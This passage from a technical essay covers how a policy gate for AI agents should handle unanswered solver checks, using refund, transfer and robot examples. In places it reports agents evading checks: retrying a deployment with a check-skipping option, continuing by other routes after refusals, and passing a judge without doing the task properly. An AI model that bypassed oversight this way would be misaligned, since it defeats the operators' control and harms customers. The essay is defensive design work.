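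The usual remedy is to exempt a few critical actions from the check. Another is to split the work. Kubernetes advises letting webhooks that modify a request fail open, then checking the final result in a separate validating step. Similarly, a layer that only fills in a refund's missing reference number could fail open, provided a later layer that checks the amount fails closed.

The strongest practical argument for failing open is that operators may switch off a gate that blocks too much of their work. In a training exercise from iximiuz Labs, a dead webhook blocks all changes to part of a cluster, and the student has to either switch it to `Ignore` or delete it. On GitHub, a user asked for a tool that would automatically switch any failing webhook to `Ignore` and cut its timeout to one second. These are anecdotes about outages, and they don't show how often operators disable a gate over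 occasional timeouts. But even a small risk of this matters. If 1 check in 1,000 goes unanswered, a gate that fails open leaves 0.1% of actions unchecked. If refusing instead carries a 1% chance that somebody turns the gate off for good at the outset, then on average 1% of actions go unchecked.

An emergency exception can relieve some of this pressure without changing the default. One sample configuration in the Kubernetes documentation fails closed but lets users with a special "breakglass" permission bypass the webhook. Only people should hold this permission, because an agent that held it could bypass its own gate.

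The value of a later audit also depends on whether anyone can reverse the action. Gatekeeper's audit makes sense for a configuration that an engineer can correct the next day, though the faulty version may do damage overnight. It makes much less sense for money sent to a stranger's account.

### Comparing the two mistakes

The two arguments conflict only as long as one default has to cover every action. For a particular action, the operator can compare costs. Let *q* be the chance that an action violates the policy, given that its check went unanswered. Let *L* be the loss if a violating action runs, and *C* the cost of refusing an action that was fine. Permitting costs *qL* on average and refusing costs (1 − *q*)*C*, so the gate should refuse when

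```
q × L  >  (1 − q) × C
```

This assumes that refusing a real violation costs nothing, and that plain refusal is the only alternative to running the action.

Take a $5,000 refund with *q* at 2% and *C* at $10, for the delay and a few minutes of a colleague's time:

```
permit:   0.02 × $5,000 = $100.00
refuse:   0.98 ×    $10 =   $9.80
```

Refusing costs about a tenth as much as allowing, and it remains cheaper unless *C* exceeds $102. Solving the inequality for *q* gives a threshold of *C* / (*L* + *C*), which is about 0.2% here. The gate should therefore refuse this refund unless fewer than about 1 in 500 unanswered refunds of this kind are violations.

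Now take a lookup of the shop's return policy, with the same *q*. A wrong lookup might do $1 of harm, and a wrong refusal might cost $0.50 because the agent has to try again:

```
permit:   0.02 × $1.00 = $0.02
refuse:   0.98 × $0.50 = $0.49
```

Here the gate should permit, and it would take a *q* above one third to change that.

Some lookups can do harm, however. In one of Kamath and colleagues' tests, an agent opened a customer's order and disclosed its details before confirming who the customer was, even though a judge model was guarding the agent. If such a leak costs the shop $500, permitting an order lookup when the solver times out costs $10 on average, while refusing it still costs $0.49. A tool's name, or the fact that it only reads data, is therefore a poor guide to whether a timeout should permit or refuse the call.

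The rule can also favour permitting a drastic action. Suppose a security agent tries to revoke an access key that appears to be stolen. Revoking the wrong key might cost $500, while leaving a stolen one active might cost $50,000. With *q* at 2%, permitting the revocation costs $10 on average and refusing it costs $49,000.

With *q* at 2% and *C* at $10, the refund decision changes at $490. Below that amount, the rule permits refunds without a completed check, including the one for the $54.04 water bottle. This is reasonable for one refund but dangerous as a standing policy, because a customer who finds a kind of order that always times out can use it repeatedly. *L* should include the losses from such repeats, or the gate should cap the total value it permits without an answer.

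Setting different defaults for different actions is simple to implement. The same Kubernetes sample that includes the "breakglass" permission defines two webhooks. Changes to access permissions go to one that fails closed, and most other changes go to one that fails open. A gate for agents could similarly store a default for each tool, with a threshold amount for tools that involve money, and refuse calls to any tool without a stored default.

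### Why *q* is not the overall violation rate

The hardest number to obtain is *q*. The share of all proposed actions that break the rules is not a reliable estimate of it, because the unanswered actions are not a random sample. The solver may fail on harmful actions much more often than on harmless ones, or the reverse.

Suppose 1% of 100,000 proposed refunds violate the policy, so 1,000 are harmful and 99,000 are harmless. Let one group go unanswered 1 time in 50 and the other 1 time in 1,000:

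| Checks that time out more | Unanswered, harmful | Unanswered, harmless | *q* | Default for a $5,000 refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful refunds | 20 | 99 | 17% | Refuse |
| Harmless refunds | 1 | 1,980 | 0.05% | Permit |

The overall violation rate is 1% in both rows, but *q* differs by a factor of more than 300, and the two values fall on opposite sides of the 0.2% threshold. The first row is more likely for a gate that has quantified rules and searches for violations. Deliberately slowing checks would raise *q* further.

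A staged gate also changes *q*. If plain evaluation settles the simple refunds first, the solver receives only the complicated ones, which may break the rules more often. *L* can differ too, because large orders produce both large refunds and formulas that are slow to solve. The average unanswered refund may therefore be worth much more than the average refund.

The operator can measure *q* by rerunning the unanswered checks overnight with a much longer limit and having a person decide any that still get no answer. Dropping these would leave the hardest checks out of the estimate, and they may have a different violation rate from the rest.

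To be 95% confident that *q* is below 0.2%, the shop needs about 1,500 unanswered checks with no violations. At 14 unanswered checks a day, collecting them would take more than three months, and longer if the shop counted only large refunds. Until then, the shop has no good evidence for letting a $5,000 refund through when the solver times out.

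## What the agent should do after an unanswered check

When a gate refuses a refund because the solver ran out of time, the customer is still waiting and the agent's task is unfinished. Take the 40-item order whose list of returned items is missing. The agent proposes a refund of $312.47, the solver looks for a set of items whose prices add up to that amount, and the gate stops the solver after 800 ms. The timeout does not show that the refund is wrong. The operator can decide in advance what the agent does next, or else that is left to the language model.

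### What agents do when they improvise

Some agents keep retrying after they are blocked. Tiffany and colleagues compared their gate with a plain list of permitted tools. On Toolathlon's long tasks, when the list lacked a tool that the agent treated as necessary, the agent retried until it reached a limit of 200. On AgentDojo's short tasks, the agents read the list in their instructions and stopped on their own. The researchers' gate reports to the agent which argument broke which rule, but 11 of the 20 AgentDojo tasks with a refusal still failed.

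Sah and colleagues studied repeated refusals on τ-bench, where the model behind the agent also judged each proposed action. The agent could revise a rejected proposal, but if the judge rejected three attempts in one turn, the system failed open and accepted the last one. Over 95% of the 2,414 runs of rejections consisted of a single rejection. The agent used up all three attempts in only 28 conversations, one of which succeeded. The judge had given the same reason each time, so more attempts would probably not have helped.

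Getting past the judge was easier than finishing the task properly:

| Model and tasks | Success without judge | Success with judge | Success with judge and no violation | Tokens with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 2.8 times as many |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.6% | 2.6 times as many |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% | 2.2 times as many |
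| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.9% | 2.0 times as many |

The extra tokens include a planning step, so the judge did not cause all of the increase. The study's low recovery rates also look less alarming beside these figures. Recovery rates measure whether the whole task succeeded after a refusal, and these small models seldom succeeded anyway. Conversations with a rejection but no tool errors succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for conversations with neither and 7.7% for those with both. One of the near-zero recovery rates for retail is based on only three rejections.

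An agent may also look for a way around the check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how an agent's deployment command failed a preliminary check and the agent retried with an option that skipped the check. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several of an agent's requests, saw it continue another way, and could no longer tell whether it respected the boundary.

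Claude Code's auto mode, which uses a model to judge actions, returns each refusal with a reason and an instruction to find a safer path. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, it turns to the user. If the agent is running unattended, the process ends. A gate with a solver could use similar limits, but its message should make clear that the check didn't finish, and list what the agent may do:

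```
status:    refund not sent
reason:    check unanswered after 800 ms
next:      name the returned items, or hand over to staff
```

Without this, the agent might tell the customer that the refund breaks the shop's rules.

### Asking the solver an easier question

Sometimes the solver only needs more time. If its run times have a heavy tail with exponent α, a search that is still running after 0.8 seconds will finish by time *t* with probability

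```
1 − (0.8 / t)^α
```

Letting these searches continue to 8 seconds therefore settles 90% of them if α is 1, and 68% if α is 0.5. Only the unanswered checks wait longer, and the agent can answer the customer's other questions in the meantime. The gate should run these searches on separate workers and read the order again before it pays. More time won't help if the solver stopped before its time limit. A check that is still unanswered after one longer attempt needs a different fallback.

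The agent can also simplify the question by listing the returned items, so that the gate only has to add up their prices and compare the total with the refund. An invented list passes if its total is right, so the warehouse still has to confirm that the items came back, as it would if the solver had answered. This method works only when one example is enough to permit the action, so it can't help when the gate permits an action because the solver returns unsat.

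A smaller action may also be easier to check. The agent could refund the $54.04 bottle now and leave the rest for later. But splitting an action can get around limits on its size. If the shop permits refunds below $490 when the solver does not answer, an agent could split $5,000 into eleven payments that each qualify, so the gate has to add up the payments for each order and customer.

The gate can instead switch to a stricter rule that it can check by evaluation alone, without a solver. Suppose an agent writes an access policy for a shared folder, and the solver can't prove in time that the policy keeps outsiders out. The stricter rule might accept only a plain list of current employees, with no wildcards or conditions. Before deployment, a solver can compare the stricter rule with the gate's full policy, as it would compare two versions of a policy, and confirm that the stricter rule never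 permits anything the full policy forbids.

The stricter rule also refuses some harmless actions, such as sharing a folder with "everyone in the finance team". If somebody later tightens the full policy, the solver has to repeat the proof, or the stricter rule may allow actions the policy now forbids.

### Acting in a form that someone can undo

A shop can record a refund as pending without paying it. A file tool can move a file to a recycle bin, and a coding agent can put its changes on a separate branch. Auto mode in Claude Code lets the agent edit files in the project folder without consulting the judge model, partly because version control lets the user review the changes.

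If the agent records the $312.47 refund as a pending payment, the solver has a whole night to check it, but the customer has to wait a day. Creating a pending payment is a different action from issuing the refund, so it needs its own rule, which the gate must be able to evaluate immediately.

This goes wrong when the reversible step has effects that nobody can reverse. For example, the customer may receive an automatic email promising the money, or spend a store credit within a minute. The gate also still fails open if a pending refund pays out after 24 hours unless somebody objects. The refund should pay out only after a completed check or a person's approval.

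### Asking a person

Unlike the solver, a member of staff can phone the warehouse to find out which items came back. But people are poor at spotting a rare dangerous action among many routine ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers that replaced one permission request in each coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

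Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was introducing an automatic replacement for these requests that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also in a test environment, so employees protecting their own shop's money may do better. But *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) also found problems with user review. It analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files, and these problems contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the command would do to the files.

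A tired reviewer is not much better than a gate that fails open. In the earlier example of $5,000 refunds, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of the violations reduces the average cost of permitting from $100 to about $86, while refusing costs $9.80.

People appear to look harder at larger and less frequent decisions. According to Anthropic, users approved 97% of permission requests in Claude Code but rejected 39% of the plans it presented. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so this doesn't show that they catch 39% of the dangerous ones. Still, it is a reason to ask people only about the cases that need their attention. The shop with 10,000 conversations a day would send staff 14,000 requests a day if it asked about every write call, but about 14 if it asked only about unanswered checks.

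The request has to explain what is uncertain. An employee who sees only "Approve refund of $312.47?" may quickly say yes, but one who reads "The list of returned items is missing, and the check did not finish" knows what to find out. The fullest of the four approval screens compared in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) shows the action's arguments, the policy, related earlier actions and their combined consequence. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that requests should also show whether the user could recover from the action.

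A request to a person needs its own deadline and default. If nobody has replied by the end of the day, the refund should stay unpaid and the agent should stop working on it. Stopping is harmless when a refund hasn't started, but stopping at other points in an agent's work can be much worse.

### The Simplex architecture

Engineers who build aircraft and robots have long had to use complex controllers that they can't fully verify. One solution is the Simplex architecture, which pairs such a controller with a simple, verified one. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

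Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting example that includes a timeout. In the example, engineers have a fast sorting program that they can't verify and a slow one, Bubble Sort, that they can verify.

1. They isolate the two programs from each other, and let the fast one rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any.
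2. They start a timer based on the speed the fast program is supposed to reach.
3. If the fast program finishes in time, a simple check goes through the list once to confirm that it is in order.
4. If the program is late or the list is out of order, Bubble Sort does the job.

The system always produces a correctly sorted list, whatever the fast program does. At worst, the result comes late.

In a vehicle, a decision module checks each command from the complex controller. If the command could put the vehicle in a state that the simple controller can't handle, the simple controller takes over. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the complex controller regains control once the system is safe and stable. The simple controller often does very little. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), for example, it typically brings the system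 to a halt.

The switch has to happen while the simple controller can still handle the situation. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated flight controller and a simpler one based on the older 747. According to Sha, the sophisticated controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the simpler one can manage. Similarly, an agent should never enter a situation where its fallback no longer works, even if every step leading there obeys the rules.

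### Shielding

Shielding applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, build a shield before the program starts learning. Engineers write down the safety rules and a rough model of everything the environment might do. An algorithm then treats the problem as a game against the environment and finds every state from which the program can always keep to the rules. At run time, the shield looks up each proposed action and replaces any that could lead out of these safe states with one that can't. Such an action always exists, because the algorithm keeps only states that have one.

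Their example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow. Once the inlet valve opens, it must stay open for at least three seconds, and up to 2 litres a second can flow in. Opening the valve at 94 litres breaks no rule at that moment, but three seconds later the tank may be full. The shield therefore keeps the valve closed above 93 litres.

The program can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield runs the first safe one. A refund agent could rank a refund to the original card first, a refund to a gift card second and a handover to staff third.

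The shield is computed in advance, so no search can time out while the program is running. The tank and its rules produce a game with only 602 states, but the number of states grows exponentially with the size of the problem. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) therefore computes the shield while the program runs, and only for states that the program could reach soon. For example, while a robot drives along a corridor, the shield computes which turns will be safe at the end. This computation has no guaranteed maximum time, so the researchers recommend the method only where the robot has an alternative, such as waiting.

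A gate could use an agent's idle time in the same way. A refund usually has few possible destinations, so the gate could check refunds to the original card and to each gift card while the model is still writing to the customer. If the agent then proposes one of these refunds for the same amount, the answer is ready.

### Whether a tool-using agent has a safe fallback

Simplex and shielding both depend on a backup that engineers know in advance to be safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof of the backup controller with checks at run time. These checks can also time out, so an agent using this method would need an approved backup before it took the risky step.

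Sha lists three properties of a good fallback: faults in the complex part can't corrupt it, it runs on time, and it works despite the expected faults. The shop's simplest option is to freeze the order and queue it for staff. If ordinary code does this, the language model can't alter or skip it, and writing one record takes milliseconds. The freeze and the queue also have to work when the solver and the model are down. As long as no step is half finished, waiting doesn't make the frozen order less safe, so this agent has a good fallback.

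A general-purpose agent with shell access often has no safe fallback. It may have started programs that keep running after it stops, or sent an email that a colleague is already acting on. Alshiekh and colleagues listed all the states the tank might reach, but nobody can do this for a general-purpose agent. An operator can create a partial fallback by running the agent in a sandbox and saving a snapshot before each task. Restoring the snapshot undoes changes to files but can't unsend an email, so actions that reach outside the sandbox need stricter rules.

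The operator also has to decide when the agent gets control back. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, distinguish between systems that return control as soon as the state is safe and latched systems, which wait for a specified release condition. A latch suits the shop better, because once an order is in the staff queue, the agent shouldn't be able to propose another refund on it until an employee releases the order.

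### When doing nothing does harm

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a hard turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues describe how an automatic system levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. A safeguard that could only refuse commands would not have helped, because the pilot had stopped issuing them.

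A robot in motion has the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose it drives towards a wall at speed *v*, can brake at rate *b*, and continues at the same speed while the solver checks its next move for up to *T* seconds. To stop before the wall, it needs a distance of at least

```
v × T  +  v² / (2b)
```

At 2 metres per second, with braking of 2 metres per second squared, the robot needs 1 metre to stop. It can travel another 1.6 metres during a time limit of 800 ms. The gate therefore has to start the check at least 2.6 metres from the wall, or have the robot slow down while the solver works. If the check starts at 2 metres and times out, the robot can't avoid the collision. For vehicles that can't stop, Hobbs and colleagues list other fallbacks, such as safe circles for aeroplanes and safe orbits for spacecraft.

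A half-finished transfer does harm more slowly. Suppose an agent takes $2,000 out of one account, and the check on the payment into the other account times out. Refusing that payment leaves the customer without the money. The natural fallback is to return the $2,000 to the first account, but the gate may have to check the return payment too, perhaps with the same slow rule.

During a live intrusion, as with the stolen access key, waiting can do more harm than a wrong action. Suppose a security agent wants to disconnect a server that an intruder controls, and the solver can't establish in time whether an essential service depends on it. The operator could prepare and test a milder response for each server in advance, such as blocking outgoing traffic for ten minutes. The gate could then run that response without a solver check while a person decides what to do next. Intruders may try to trigger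 the response to disrupt the company, so the operator should limit how often it can run and exclude servers that must never go offline.

### Checking the whole sequence before its first step

The customer in the transfer example lost access to the money because the gate checked the second step only after the first had run. It can instead check both before any money moves:

```
permit the withdrawal only if
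      the payment into the new account is allowed
 AND  returning the money is allowed if that payment fails
```

If the solver times out now, the $2,000 is still in the first account and the agent can safely stop. A formula that covers more steps may take longer to solve, which can cause more timeouts, but they all happen when they do little damage. The plan checks of He and colleagues have the same advantage because they run before the agent's first tool call.

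The second condition is needed because an approved sequence can still fail partway. The receiving bank might reject the payment, or the customer might close the account. The gate should store the approval for returning the money and let ordinary code return it, so that recovery needs neither the solver nor the model. This stored approval should cover only this amount and these accounts, and last only as long as the transfer takes.

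Where possible, the operator should combine the steps into one tool that either completes both or changes nothing. Databases can do this for two accounts at the same bank. Between two banks, there is always a moment when the money has left one and not reached the other, so the agent needs an approved way to return the money.

### Choosing a fallback for a refund

For the shop, the choice depends on whether anyone can undo the action, how much the shop could lose, and how long the customer can wait. The amounts and waiting times below are examples:

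| Action with an unanswered check | Can someone undo it? | Possible loss | Time available | What the gate does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up the return policy | Nothing to undo | About $1 | Seconds | Permits it |
| Store credit for the water bottle | Yes, until the customer spends it | $54.04 | A day | Issues it locked, and unlocks it after a completed check |
| Refund of $312.47 with no list of returned items | Hardly, once paid | $312.47 | Hours | Asks the agent to name the items and the warehouse to confirm them, otherwise asks staff |
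| Refund of $5,000 | Hardly, once paid | $5,000 | A day or two | Continues the check for longer, then asks staff, and refuses if nobody replies |
| Refund after the agent has cancelled the customer's replacement order | Yes, until the replacement stock is sold | The refund, or a customer with neither goods nor money | Minutes | Restores the replacement order, as approved before the first step |

The operator should store these choices beside the rules for each tool, and ordinary code should apply them. If the language model could choose the row, hostile instructions in a customer's message could make it treat a $5,000 refund like a lookup.
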